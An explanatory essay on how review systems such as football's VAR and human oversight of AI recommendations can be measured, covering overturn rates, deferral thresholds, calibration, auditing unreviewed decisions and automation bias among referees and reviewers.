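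In sport, most of the delay from a video review has already happened by the time the referee reaches the monitor, whatever the referee then decides. The wish to keep the game moving can therefore justify a high bar for sending the referee to the monitor, but it does little to justify a high bar for changing the decision there. Football uses the same phrase, "clear and obvious", for both bars.

Dorf argues that a high bar for reversal may not save time. Officials cannot know how strong the evidence is until they have looked at it, so the bar has little effect on whether they look. The bar can also make a review longer, because officials who quickly conclude that a call was wrong must keep checking other angles until they are certain. His argument applies less well to football, where the VAR watches the footage before deciding whether to involve the referee.

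Mungan's model covers that second step. It implies that the VAR should never alert the referee to a decision that is more likely right than wrong, unless reviews have a separate benefit, such as making supporters feel the procedure is fair. The VAR should also be more certain of an error if the referee may ignore the advice, because a stoppage that changes nothing is a waste. Suppose correcting a wrong decision does as much good as overturning a right one does harm, and a stoppage does a fifth as much harm. The VAR should then be at least 60% sure of an error if the referee always accepts the advice, and at least 70% sure if the referee accepts it half the time.

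The model assumes, however, that the referee learns nothing at the monitor that the VAR does not know. If the referee remembers something about a tackle that the VAR could not see or hear, an extra look can be worthwhile even when the VAR thinks the decision is probably right.

### When a machine should hand a case to a person

AI researchers study a similar choice with the roles reversed. The machine makes, or is about to make, the first decision, and a rule determines which cases go to a person. This rule sets the threshold for reviewing a decision rather than overturning it, because the person may well agree with the machine.

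In 1970, Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer by weighing the penalty for an error against the penalty for declining, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026). If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener developed this into what researchers now call selective prediction, which balances the share of cases a system answers against its error rate on those cases.

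Selective prediction doesn't specify what happens to the cases the machine declines to decide. A later line of work, learning to defer, also estimates how well a person would do on each case. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces it to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and to Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. In its basic form, the system hands over a case when the person is more likely to be right than the machine. A machine that is 70% likely to be right should therefore keep a case if the person is 60% likely to be right, while one that is 90% likely to be right should hand it over if the person is 95% likely to be right.

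A simple confidence threshold would treat those two cases the wrong way round, but it is still a common baseline. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) tests it alongside methods that estimate the expert's performance, and adds an adjustable margin to one of them, so that the person must outperform the machine by a set amount. This margin could represent the cost of the person's time.

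Estimating the person's accuracy is hardest where the person is most useful. A doctor who has treated someone for years may know things that are not in the record, and a system that could predict those things perfectly would hardly need the doctor. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a deferral system without this information will generally make avoidable mistakes about who should decide, unless the information never changes whether the doctor or the system is the better judge.

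All these rules depend on what the machine's confidence score means. A score is calibrated if the system is right in 90% of the cases where it gives a probability of 90%, and likewise for other probabilities. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, and *Trust but Verify* (2026) points to an added difficulty with language models, which spread their probability over many possible wordings of an answer. Suppose a hospital keeps every automated decision with a confidence of at least 90%, expecting no more than one error in ten. If the system is right only 70% of the time at those scores, three in ten of these unreviewed decisions are wrong.

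Poor calibration matters less when the system only has to rank its cases. A team that can check 5% of decisions needs to know which are the least certain, and scores that are all too high can still put them in the right order. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes this point about selective prediction. Ranking is not enough when a rule compares the machine's confidence with a person's accuracy or guarantees a maximum error rate.

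One remedy is to set the threshold from measured errors instead of trusting the score. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) tries possible thresholds on questions with known answers. It calculates a cautious upper limit on the error rate among the answers the system would give at each threshold, then chooses the most permissive threshold whose limit meets the target. Such a guarantee holds only while new questions resemble the test set.

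Training a model to decline to answer can also look more successful than it is. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of such training comes largely from better answers and much less from better decisions about when to decline. Someone who judges a deferral system only by its final accuracy could easily miss the difference.

Miscalibration can also mislead the person who reviews the machine's decision. Suppose a system reports 99% confidence in decisions that are right only 92% of the time. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct decisions. A reviewer who believed the system's score would put the chance of an error in a flagged decision at 48% and let the decision stand, when the real chance is 89%.

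Good calibration may still not improve people's decisions. Nalisnick and colleagues describe one study in which people did better with scores that were deliberately too high or too low, and another in which scores helped whether or not they were calibrated. This is possibly because people have information of their own. A score that is right on average across all cases can still be wrong for cases where the reviewer has a particular reason for doubt.

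## What do overturn rates show about a review system?

The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. Calculating it takes only a list of reviews and their results. A high rate could mean that the system catches mistakes or that reviewers change whatever decisions they are given, but the rate alone cannot establish either.

### The 95% at the monitor

Walker, Staniforth and colleagues (2026), in *Psychology at the screen*, counted 250 visits by Premier League referees to the pitchside monitor in the 1,520 matches from 2021/22 to 2024/25, or about one visit every six matches. Referees changed their decision 233 times and kept it 12 times. In the other five, the referee had not seen the incident and so had no real decision to change. Excluding those five, the overturn rate was 95%.

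The researchers took their data from Sky Sports match reports and did not judge whether any decision was correct, before or after the visit. The 95% therefore measures how often referees changed their decisions, whether rightly or wrongly. The reports also did not show who had asked for each review, so Walker and colleagues assumed, reasonably, that it was the VAR.

If so, we should expect a high overturn rate, because the VAR's check has already filtered out most correct decisions. Referees may also defer to the VAR, but we can't tell from the 95% rate whether they do. Baseball players, who challenge ball-strike calls without seeing a replay, succeed only slightly more than half the time.

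The overturn rate also depends on how readily the VAR recommends a review. Walker and colleagues cite a study of the top Dutch league by Garretsen and others, which found that younger, less experienced and lower-ranked VARs recommended more interventions and that referees rejected their advice more often. These VARs may have been sending weaker cases, but referees may also have trusted them less. A league could raise its overturn rate by telling VARs to send only the most certain cases, but more errors would go uncorrected.

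The 12 decisions that referees kept are too few to support much of a conclusion. Nine concerned the home team, but we would expect about seven, since 60% of all the decisions Walker and colleagues analysed did. They suggest that nearby home supporters may influence referees at the monitor, and propose moving the monitor into the tunnel. They found no statistical effect of home advantage, the score, the time or the attendance, though with 12 cases their test could have detected only a very large one.

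A decision can be wrong even if it stands after review. In Arsenal's match against Hull City this season, Hull's Mendy pulled down Havertz in the penalty area. The VAR sent the referee to the monitor, but he still gave no penalty. All five members of the Key Match Incidents Panel thought Arsenal should have had one, according to VnExpress' *20 quyết định gây tranh cãi của trọng tài Ngoại hạng Anh* (2026), which draws on the Daily Mail. The review lowers the overturn rate just as an unnecessary review would, even though the VAR had found a real error.

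### Three systems compared

Suppose again that officials get 80 of 1,000 decisions wrong. The table compares three review systems that could check those decisions.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Decisions overturned | 19 | 70 | 19 |
| Overturn rate | 95% | 70% | 95% |
| Errors corrected | 19 | 70 | 12 |
| Correct decisions reversed | 0 | 0 | 7 |
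| Wrong decisions after review | 61 | 10 | 75 |

System B has the lowest overturn rate and leaves by far the fewest errors. It reviews many more decisions, including 30 that it leaves unchanged, so it finds errors that System A does not review. Systems A and C have the same overturn rate, but more than a third of System C's reversals turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

A little algebra shows why the rate can mislead. Let n be the number of reviews, r the number of errors corrected and w the number of correct decisions reversed. Then:

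overturn rate = (r + w) / n

reduction in errors = r − w

A wrong reversal raises the overturn rate as much as a correct one, even though it adds an error instead of removing one. The rate also excludes errors that nobody reviewed.

In the second round of this Premier League season, for example, the league counted two VAR reviews. Both led to a change, and the KMI Panel agreed with both, so the overturn rate was 100% with no wrong reversals. But in its published votes on the round's 27 incidents, the panel judged six of the original decisions wrong. Four of those six stood, and the panel blamed the VAR for only one of the four. Two others were errors below the threshold for intervention, and the last was a missing second yellow card, which the VAR had no power to review.

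### Accuracy before and after review

Measuring whether a review system reduces errors requires judging whether the decisions were correct. Spitz, Wagemans and colleagues (2020) did this in *Video assistant referees (VAR)* for 2,195 matches in 13 countries during football's early use of video review. VARs made 9,732 checks, which led to 795 reviews (534 at the monitor and 261 VAR-only). The share of correct decisions rose from 92.1% to 98.3%.

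In every 1,000 decisions, that means 79 errors before review and 17 afterwards. These figures are much more informative than an overturn rate, because they account for missed errors and subtract wrong reversals from right ones. But they show only the net improvement, which could come from correcting 62 errors and reversing no correct decisions, or from correcting 72 errors and wrongly reversing ten correct decisions. A league would want to know which, because reviewers in the second system need better training or better footage.

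The researchers also left out the "grey zone", which Walker and colleagues describe as decisions on which the five to ten referees who judged them did not all agree. This makes it easier to say what counts as an error, but it removes the cases that are hardest for a VAR, so the 98.3% applies only to decisions with an agreed answer.

In the trials, the median review at the monitor took 62 seconds, and there were between four and five checks per match. System B would leave 51 fewer errors in every 1,000 decisions than System A, and at that pace its 80 extra reviews would add about 22 seconds to the average match. The actual delay would probably be longer, because a median takes little account of the longest reviews.

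Referees in the trials went to the monitor about once every four matches, compared with once every six in the Premier League seasons that Walker and colleagues studied. The Premier League's high threshold may explain the difference, but the trials also covered different leagues and earlier seasons.

### How the KMI Panel's figures add up

The Premier League's accuracy figures come from the KMI Panel. After two rounds of the 2026/27 season, the league reported that the panel had judged 56 incidents and found 84% of decisions correct on the field and 96% correct after VAR.

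We can check these percentages against the votes for the first and second rounds. The panel thought nine of the 56 original decisions were wrong, which gives the 84% accuracy before VAR. VARs changed four of the nine, and the panel supported every change. Five wrong decisions remained, so 51 of the 56 were correct after VAR, which is 91% rather than 96%.

The published figure is possible only if three of the five remaining errors count as correct. These must be the penalty decisions involving McGinn, Alisson and Bogle, which the panel thought wrong but not clearly and obviously wrong. For the second round alone, the league reported 21 decisions led by the referee, with 76% correct on the field and 90% after VAR. Five of the 21 were wrong and the VAR corrected one of them, which makes 81% correct. (The round's other correction was to an assistant referee's offside decision.) The 90% figure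 is also possible only if errors count as correct, in this case the Alisson and Bogle decisions.

This is a defensible way to judge VARs, who are supposed to leave such decisions alone, but it makes the comparison inconsistent. The three are counted as errors in the figure for decisions on the field and as correct in the figure after VAR, although nobody changed them. Of the apparent improvement of 12 percentage points, about seven come from corrections and five from the change in what counts as an error.

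The next table applies several rules to the same 56 incidents. The last row follows the approach of Spitz and colleagues and leaves out the six incidents on which the panel split over the original decision.

| Rule | Correct on the field | Correct after VAR |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's majority decides | 47 of 56 (84%) | 51 of 56 (91%) |
| Errors below the threshold count as correct | 50 of 56 (89%) | 54 of 56 (96%) |
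| The published figures | 84% | 96% |
| Only unanimous votes count | 44 of 50 (88%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |

VAR improved accuracy by seven or eight points under any rule applied consistently, but two rounds are a very small sample. Both errors that remain under the stricter counts come from one tackle, Maatsen's on Guimaraes, which the panel recorded as both a missed penalty and a missed second yellow card.

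Percentages from different studies are even harder to compare. The Premier League reported that 87% of on-field decisions were correct in the first 20 rounds of 2024/25, up from 84% at the same stage a year earlier. Spitz and colleagues found 92.1% in the trials, but the referees there were not necessarily better. The VARs in the trials checked more than four incidents per match, many of them presumably routine, whereas the KMI Panel has judged fewer than three per match this season. A list limited to the most important or disputed incidents will usually contain a larger share of errors.

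### Errors that never reached a review

The KMI Panel also counts VAR errors, which include both failures to intervene and wrong interventions. Sports Mole's *VAR is not the problem, English officials are* (2026) gives the totals:

| Season | Matches | VAR errors | Errors per 100 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 380 | 38 | 10.0 |
| 2023/24 | 380 | 31 | 8.2 |
| 2024/25 | 380 | 18 | 4.7 |
| 2025/26 | 380 | 25 | 6.6 |
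| 2026/27, first 100 matches | 100 | 6 | 6.0 |

Sports Mole adds these up to get 118, which it calls unacceptably high for a system meant to remove clear mistakes. The yearly rates improved greatly up to 2024/25, but some of that improvement has since been lost. The totals also leave out many wrong decisions. The Miami Herald notes that the 2025/26 count excludes referees' errors that the panel thought too small for the VAR to correct.

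Most VAR errors are failures to intervene. In 2025/26, 22 of the 25 errors were missed interventions and three were wrong interventions, according to BBC Sport's figures in Adom Online. GhanaWeb's *VAR Errors Increase* (2026), also based on BBC Sport's reporting, compares the first half of that season with the first half of the previous one. Missed interventions rose from seven to 11, while wrong interventions fell from three to two. Someone who looked only at the decisions VARs had changed would have seen a slight improvement, although total errors rose by 30%.

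We can compare these numbers with the 95%, though only approximately, because some VAR errors concern offside and other facts that would not need the monitor. Referees changed an average of 58 decisions a season at the monitor in the four seasons that Walker and colleagues studied. In the last three of those seasons, the panel found an average of 29 VAR errors a season. If most of these were also failures to intervene, the VAR missed about one decision that it should have sent to the referee for every two or three that referees changed at the monitor.

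A recent dispute shows how the overturn rate can leave out a wrong decision. In the last minutes of Arsenal's 2–2 draw with Manchester City on 29 November, a City header towards goal struck the arm of Arsenal's Gyokeres. The referee gave no penalty, and the VAR agreed after a long review, judging that the arm was in a natural position close to the body (VnExpress). City demanded an explanation, and the former referee Mark Halsey called it one of the clearest handballs you could see. Even if he is right, the incident will not affect the share of monitor visits that end in a change, because the referee never went to the monitor.

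Dividing errors by interventions also doesn't necessarily give the share of interventions that were wrong, because a VAR can make an error by failing to intervene. Bold's *Dommerformand tilfreds efter 70 VAR-indgreb og ni VAR-fejl* (2026) reports that Denmark's top league had 70 VAR interventions and nine VAR errors last season, against a target of five errors. Some or all of the nine may have been failures to intervene, so we can't conclude that 13% of the interventions were wrong.

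### Checking decisions that nobody reviewed

The KMI Panel can find missed errors because it also reviews incidents in which the VAR did not intervene. The league began publishing the panel's results every Wednesday morning this season, according to the Newcastle United Supporters Trust's *FSA x ProRef Meeting at Premier League HQ 26th October 2026* (2026). Five people can review a few dozen incidents a week this way, but they could not do so for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day.

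A review system needs to check a random sample of its unreviewed decisions. Checking only complaints or suspicious cases would miss the errors that nobody noticed, which may be the most worrying. Because every decision has a known chance of being sampled, reviewers can use the errors they find to estimate the total number.

If the one decision that System A reviewed and kept was correct, its 980 unreviewed decisions contain 61 errors, or about 6%. A random sample of 100 of them would contain six errors on average, though chance could easily make it two or ten. The resulting estimate would be imprecise, but good enough to show that a system with a 95% overturn rate is missing many errors.

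Rare errors require larger samples to detect. If System B was right about all the decisions it kept, its 900 unreviewed decisions contain only ten errors. A sample of 100 would contain none of them about three times in ten. As a rough rule, if a sample of n decisions contains no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. Showing that fewer than 1% of unreviewed decisions are wrong therefore takes about 300 checks without an error, and showing that fewer than one in 1,000 are wrong takes about 3,000.

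An auditor can learn more from the same number of checks by checking doubtful cases more often, as long as the estimate corrects for the different checking rates. Suppose 100 of System A's unreviewed decisions were close calls and 880 were routine. The auditor checks half of the close calls and finds 20 errors, then checks one in 20 of the routine calls and finds one. Each error among the close calls counts as two, and the one among the routine calls counts as 20, which gives an estimate of 60 errors. Most of the uncertainty comes from the routine calls, where finding one more error would have raised the estimate to 80.

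The reversed decisions need checking too. There are usually few enough to check them all, and in System C this would reveal the seven wrong reversals at once. In both kinds of audit, the checkers should ideally not know what the original official or the reviewer decided, so that they do not simply agree. They also need a rule for disputed cases, which they should apply equally to decisions before and after review.

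### Appeals against automated decisions

When a machine makes the first decision and a person reviews it, the overturn rate is often called an override or reversal rate, and it has the same weaknesses. If staff override 2% of a system's decisions and are right every time, the system could be wrong 2% of the time with staff catching every error, or wrong 10% of the time with staff catching one error in five.

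Online platforms make automated judgments on a large scale, using software to remove posts that seem to break their rules. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to let users complain about such decisions, and bars them from settling complaints by automated means alone. These platforms must also publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse.

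Suppose software removes 10,000 posts, users complain about 500 of the removals, and staff restore 200 posts. The reversal rate is 40%, and 2% of all the removed posts are restored. Neither figure is the software's error rate, although a critic might cite the first and the company the second. The error rate is unknown because nobody has checked the other 9,500 removals. People with a good case are probably more likely to complain, but many people will not know that they can, or will not think it worth the trouble.

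A random sample would narrow this down. If reviewers checked 300 of the unchallenged removals and found 15 mistakes, we could estimate that about 475 of the 9,500 were wrong. Including the 200 restored posts, the error rate would be nearly 7% if staff had decided all 500 complaints correctly. Some of the 300 complaints they rejected may have been justified, so reviewers would need to check a sample of those too.

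Appeals also reveal little about harmful posts that the software left online. The Act lets people who reported a post complain if the platform keeps it up, but a harmful post that nobody reported produces no complaint. To estimate how many such posts there are, the platform would have to sample the posts its software allowed. The Act partly addresses this gap by requiring platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, which they cannot work out from complaints alone.

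## Do reviewers defer to the screen, the system or each other?

Premier League referees who go to the pitchside monitor change their decision 95% of the time. Selection could explain this if VARs recommend a review only after a plain mistake, since nearly every decision that reaches the monitor would then need changing. Deference could also explain it, because a referee invited to the monitor knows that a colleague who has seen the replays thinks the decision is wrong. Walker and colleagues, who counted the visits, say selection may account for the high rate, but they had no data on what the referees were thinking and recommend interviewing them.

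### Telling selection from deference

A 95% overturn rate can include no wrong reversals or many, as in Systems A and C above. To distinguish selection from deference, we need to know how often referees change correct decisions.

The KMI Panel's findings allow a rough estimate of how often referees defer to a VAR who is wrong. Based on figures from Walker and colleagues, referees review about 61 decisions a season at the monitor, changing 58 and keeping three. In 2025/26, the panel found three wrong interventions by VARs. If those three led referees to change correct decisions at the monitor, and the three decisions that referees kept were also correct, then VARs sent back six correct decisions and referees changed half of them. On these assumptions, the other 55 decisions were errors, which the referees corrected.

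On these numbers, selection accounts for most of the 95%, but referees reject only half of the mistaken recommendations. The estimate is fragile because it combines data from different seasons and relies on very few cases. Some wrong interventions never involve the monitor, and referees can also be wrong to keep their original decision, as the panel thought when the referee gave no penalty against Hull's Mendy in the match with Arsenal.

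An experiment would give a better answer. Researchers could show referees clips of decisions that a panel agrees were correct, telling half the referees that a VAR had recommended a change and the other half that the clips were picked at random. If the first group changed 40% of the decisions and the second group 10%, the recommendation would account for the difference. A few dozen independent judgments in each group would be enough to detect an effect that large.

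Some trust in the VAR is reasonable. If nine in ten recommendations are right, as in the estimate above, the odds are 9 to 1 against the original decision before the referee sees any footage. But the VAR based the recommendation on much the same footage, so the referee should not treat the replay as independent confirmation.

Sometimes the VAR also tells the referee what the decision should be. Football Legal's *KNVB Disciplinary Committee, 7 March 2019, no 1819-248, Mr Rutten (VVV-Venlo)* describes a Dutch match in which the referee showed Moreno Rutten a yellow card for a foul. The VAR told the referee that in his opinion the foul deserved a red. The referee then watched the footage and sent Rutten off. It is impossible to tell whether the footage alone would have persuaded the referee.

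### Do referees treat all VARs alike?

If referees simply followed advice, it would matter little which VAR gave it, so differences between VARs offer another test of deference. *Who Rules in Times of the Video Assistant Referee?* (Garretsen, Stoker and colleagues, 2024) analyses 531 matches in the top Dutch league from 2019 to 2021, which averaged 0.97 reviews each. The referees had worked in the league for nine years on average and the VARs for just under six, although both came from the same pool and officials switched between the roles.

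A VAR with ten years less experience recommended about 0.27 more reviews per match, more than a quarter of the average. The measure of decisions that stood after review was 0.22 higher. Younger VARs showed a similar pattern, as expected, because age and experience largely go together.

Garretsen and colleagues infer that inexperienced VARs are more often wrong in their recommendations, but the data support a weaker conclusion. Their analysis of confirmed decisions covers all 531 matches, although about 40% of matches had no review, so it appears to measure confirmations per match rather than per review. VARs who recommend more reviews will then tend to have more decisions confirmed, even if referees reject the same share of their advice. If the measure is a simple count, though, about four in five of the extra reviews left the decision unchanged, which suggests that the extra reviews inexperienced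 VARs recommended were mainly weak cases.

The result for rank is less certain. The Dutch association numbers its ranks from 1 (highest) to 5 (lowest). With that numbering, the negative coefficients would mean that lower-ranked VARs recommended fewer reviews, but Garretsen and colleagues report the opposite. They may have reversed the numbers for the analysis.

The Dutch study also found no effect of the difference in rank between the referee and the VAR. If referees deferred to seniority, we would expect them to accept more advice from VARs who outranked them. Research on other workplaces had suggested that high-status professionals often disregard lower-status colleagues whose job is to check them, such as safety auditors in laboratories. The Dutch data show no clear sign of that either.

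The Premier League figures cannot show whether some VARs are easier to refuse. The 12 decisions that referees kept involved eight VARs. One VAR accounted for three of them, but that could easily be chance.

### Slow motion and confident pictures

The footage can also influence a referee without anyone expressing an opinion. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz, Moors and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 test of this by Caruso, Burns and Converse. Participants watched surveillance footage of a robber shooting a shop assistant. The odds of a unanimous verdict of first-degree murder were four times as high among mock juries that saw it only in slow motion. Viewers also judged a helmet-to-helmet hit in American football to be more intentional at slow speed, perhaps because the player seemed to have more time to think. Showing both speeds reduced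 the effect.

Those viewers were not referees, so Spitz and colleagues tested 88 elite referees from five European countries on 60 tackles from international matches. Each referee saw half the tackles at normal speed and half at quarter speed, and chose no card, a yellow card or a red card for each. Two former international referees had set the reference answers, with help from UEFA's chief refereeing officer when they disagreed.

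The referees matched the reference answer 61% of the time at normal speed and 63% in slow motion, not a significant difference. But slow motion made them harsher, multiplying the odds of a more severe sanction by about 2.5. The statistical model's coefficients imply the following chances for a typical referee and tackle.

| Reference answer | Referee's decision | Normal speed | Slow motion |
|---|---|---|---|
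| No card | Yellow or red card | 51% | 72% |
| Yellow card | Red card | 6% | 13% |
| Red card | Red card | 41% | 63% |

In slow motion, referees identified more of the red-card tackles but also punished more of the others too severely. In signal detection terms, their criterion shifted towards harsher decisions, while their sensitivity hardly changed. The figures in the first row are the least certain, because only six of the 60 tackles deserved no card.

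For *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, Mather and Breivik (2020) tested 80 of the 100 professional officials who handle matches in England's top two divisions. On average, they judged an incident deliberate 54% of the time in slow motion and 56% at normal speed, a difference that chance could explain. Slow motion made yellow-card incidents seem milder and red-card incidents seem worse, which helped the officials distinguish between them. Clip order made little difference, although contact seemed heavier when the slow clip came first.

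The researchers prepared their clips differently, which may explain the disagreement. Spitz and colleagues showed the same action at both speeds, so the slow clips lasted four times as long. Mather and Breivik made every clip last six seconds, so the normal-speed version included more of the build-up. Mather and Breivik's officials also saw two clips of each incident before deciding, while Spitz and colleagues' referees saw one.

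More recent evidence again points towards a bias, though not specifically among elite referees. *The impact of video speed on intention attribution* (2026) reports four experiments, three with animated stick figures and one with real sports footage, each with between 81 and 104 participants. In three of the four, including the one with real footage, participants saw more intent as the video slowed down. The reactions of bystanders in the animation altered the effect, but whether the crowd noise was positive or negative made no difference.

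Slow motion therefore probably makes many viewers see more intent, though the evidence on elite referees is mixed. IFAB's advice to judge the intensity of a challenge at normal speed takes little effort to follow and seems sensible. The VAR's choice of first clip also matters, because a slow close-up of the contact may persuade the referee that the VAR is right before the referee has seen the whole tackle.

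Computer animations present a related problem. In *You cannot be serious!* (2008), Collins and Evans argued that ball-tracking reconstructions can easily give viewers the impression of seeing exactly what happened. Software estimates the ball's path from a series of camera images, but viewers see a single path with no sign of the possible error. For years, cricket commentators simply described what the animation showed, even when it predicted where the ball would have gone if it had not hit the batter's leg.

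Collins and Evans proposed showing confidence levels and attaching "health warnings" to the reconstructions. They did not test how viewers react to the reconstructions, so their claim about misplaced confidence is plausible but unproven. In comments later published by Cardiff University, Collins praised cricket for recognising that ball tracking has a region of uncertainty.

### When the system fails

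Automation deference means accepting a system's output, or lack of output, with less checking than the evidence calls for. Football's best-known example comes from Aston Villa's match against Sheffield United in 2020. Villa's goalkeeper, Orjan Nyland, carried the ball over his own goal line, but the goal-line system sent no signal to the referee's watch or earpiece. Hawk-Eye, which supplies the system, apologised. In a statement quoted by Newstalk, it said the goalkeeper, a defender and the goalpost had blocked much of the view of all seven cameras, and that it had never seen so much blocked in more than 9,000 matches.

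Given the system's record, the referee had good reason to trust it when it gave no signal. The VAR had better evidence, because replays clearly showed the ball over the line. NBC Sports notes that play continued for 69 seconds before the next break, which left time to act. According to Sky Sports, the referees' organisation confirmed that the VAR was allowed to check goals. But after the officials on the pitch received no signal, the VAR did not intervene.

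This looks like deference to a machine, although the VAR may also have thought that goal-line decisions were not part of the job. The design made the mistake easier because the watch, which stays silent when the ball has not crossed the line, also stayed silent when the cameras could not see the ball. With a separate signal for a failed reading, the officials would have known to look at the replay.

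The failure at Wimbledon in 2025 is a weaker example. During a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, someone accidentally switched off the electronic line calling on one side of Centre Court. The BBC's *'Human error'* reports that the organisers first attributed the failure to operator error on a single point. They later found that the system had been off for a whole game and had missed three calls.

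The chair umpire did not know that the system was off, but he made two of the three calls himself, according to Gulf News' *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error*. On the third, Pavlyuchenkova had a point to win the game at 4–4 when Kartal hit the ball long. The umpire saw it land out and stopped play, but after consulting the review official, he had the point replayed instead of awarding it to Pavlyuchenkova. Kartal won the game, though Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

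The umpire made two calls that the system had missed, so he was not following it blindly. But he does seem to have trusted it too much, because two missed calls in one game should have suggested a fault. The replayed point may have had more to do with procedure than with trust in the system, since the organisers said that he had followed the established process. *Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova says she 'gets Jelena Ostapenko's point'* adds that the Grand Slam rulebook did not make clear when an umpire could overrule the system. The men's tour had already amended its rules after missed calls at two tournaments in 2024. Wimbledon changed its system after the failure, according to Sky Sports.

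### People checking AI recommendations

Researchers can measure how much reviewers defer to an AI system by looking at cases where the system is wrong. Pan's *The HITL Rubber Stamp Problem* ("HITL" stands for "human in the loop") describes a 2023 study in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to under 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 45.5% among the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job.

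This is a large effect, unless the cases with wrong suggestions were much harder than the rest. Experience helped considerably, but even the experienced radiologists reached the right answer in fewer than half of the cases the system got wrong. An organisation that relied on them to catch the system's errors would miss most of those errors.

Pan also describes a 2024 experiment at Harvard Business School with 228 evaluators. Those who saw AI recommendations were 19 percentage points more likely than a control group to agree with them, and a written rationale added another five points. Pan suggests that reviewers see less reason to redo work that the system has already explained, and concludes that better explanations made oversight worse.

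Greater agreement with a system does not by itself show that people are deferring to it. If the system is usually right, people who agree with it more often may be making better decisions. A useful explanation would increase agreement with correct recommendations and reduce agreement with wrong ones. To find out whether an explanation does this, we have to measure agreement separately for correct and wrong recommendations.

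Approval rates have the same weakness when people supervise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, 20 of which a careful supervisor would refuse. The careful supervisor approves 98% of the requests, and someone who clicks "approve" every time approves 100%. The rates differ by only two percentage points, although the second supervisor lets through all 20 bad actions. The careful supervisor also has to stay alert through an average of 49 acceptable requests for each bad one.

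The time reviewers spend can be more revealing. Pan describes an insurance company whose doctors signed off more than 300,000 automated denials of claims in bulk over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can properly assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so we can tell that the doctors were deferring even if we don't know how many denials were wrong. Referees in football's early VAR trials typically spent about a minute at the monitor, which at least gave them time to disagree.

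### Ways to keep a reviewer independent

Warning reviewers about the problem is easy, but it may not help much. Spitz and colleagues doubt that reminding people they are watching slow motion would be enough, because people often fail to correct fully for an influence they know about. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the European Union's AI Act nevertheless relies partly on awareness of automation bias.

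A stronger remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the recommendation. Football similarly requires the referee to make a decision before any review. Referees still change nearly every decision at the monitor, but we can see when they have changed their minds. If a reviewer sees an AI system's answer first and agrees with it, we cannot tell whether they would have reached the same answer alone.

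Suppose a reviewer answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions before seeing the system's answers, and the two disagree on 100. The system is right on 70 of those and the reviewer on 30. The reviewer then sees the system's answers and switches to them on 65 of the 70 and on 25 of the 30. The reviewer is now right on 70 of the disputed questions, which is 40 more than before but no more than the system alone, so the review took time without making the final answers more accurate than the system's.

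An organisation would miss this if it recorded only reviewers' final answers. Recording their initial answers too takes longer, because they have to do the whole task instead of checking someone else's work, but a random sample of cases may be enough. People may also become attached to an answer they have written down, so it is worth counting how often they wrongly refuse to switch as well as how often they wrongly give in.

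Hiding the recommendation prevents the reviewer from copying it. This is difficult in football, because a referee who is sent to the monitor knows that the VAR thinks the decision was wrong. To hide that opinion, VARs would also have to send referees to review decisions that seemed correct, which would stop matches for no other reason. It is easier with AI systems. For example, a hospital could have a radiologist read a scan without seeing the system's suggestion, then compare the two answers. The method does not work when the recommendation is itself what the reviewer must check, such as a command that an AI agent proposes to run.

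Organisations can also test reviewers by deliberately inserting wrong recommendations, known as seeded errors. If reviewers reject ten out of 50, the estimated catch rate is 20%, though the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 34%. The organisation must make sure that a seeded error never takes effect, even if a reviewer accepts it. The errors should also resemble the system's real mistakes, because reviewers may catch absurd errors but miss realistic ones.

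Seeding can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases and seeding raises this to 6%, reviewers see an error about every 17 cases instead of every 50. This may make them more alert, which is useful while the seeding continues, but their measured catch rate may be higher than it would be in ordinary work.

A league could not deliberately introduce errors in a real match, but in training it could show referees correct decisions from old matches, tell them the VAR had recommended a change, and count how many of those decisions they changed.

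## How does the prospect of review change the first decision?

Knowing that a decision may be reviewed can change what an official first decides. An official who expects the system to catch mistakes may take less care. But a review can also show a whole stadium that the official was wrong, which is a reason to take more care.

Older research on baseball suggests that scrutiny improves umpires' calls. UT Austin News' *Batter Out* (2007) reports that umpires were more likely to call strikes for pitchers of their own race or ethnicity, but that electronic monitoring reduced this bias. Umpires are also much more accurate when a call strongly affects the game. In an article from the University of Maryland, the researcher Archsmith attributes this to umpires' dislike of the spotlight, though they may simply concentrate harder on important pitches.

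Officials may also start making different mistakes, without becoming more or less careful. Suppose a line judge thinks there is a probability q that a ball landed in. A mistaken "in" call costs the judge c_in in embarrassment and arguments, and a mistaken "out" call costs c_out. The judge does best to call the ball in when:

q > c_in / (c_in + c_out)

If the two mistakes are equally unpleasant, the judge calls the ball in whenever it seems more likely in than out. If review makes a mistaken "out" call one and a half times as unpleasant as a mistaken "in" call, a 40% chance that the ball was in is enough for the judge to call it in. The judge then makes more mistaken "in" calls and fewer mistaken "out" calls, with the same eyesight and effort.

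### Line calls in tennis

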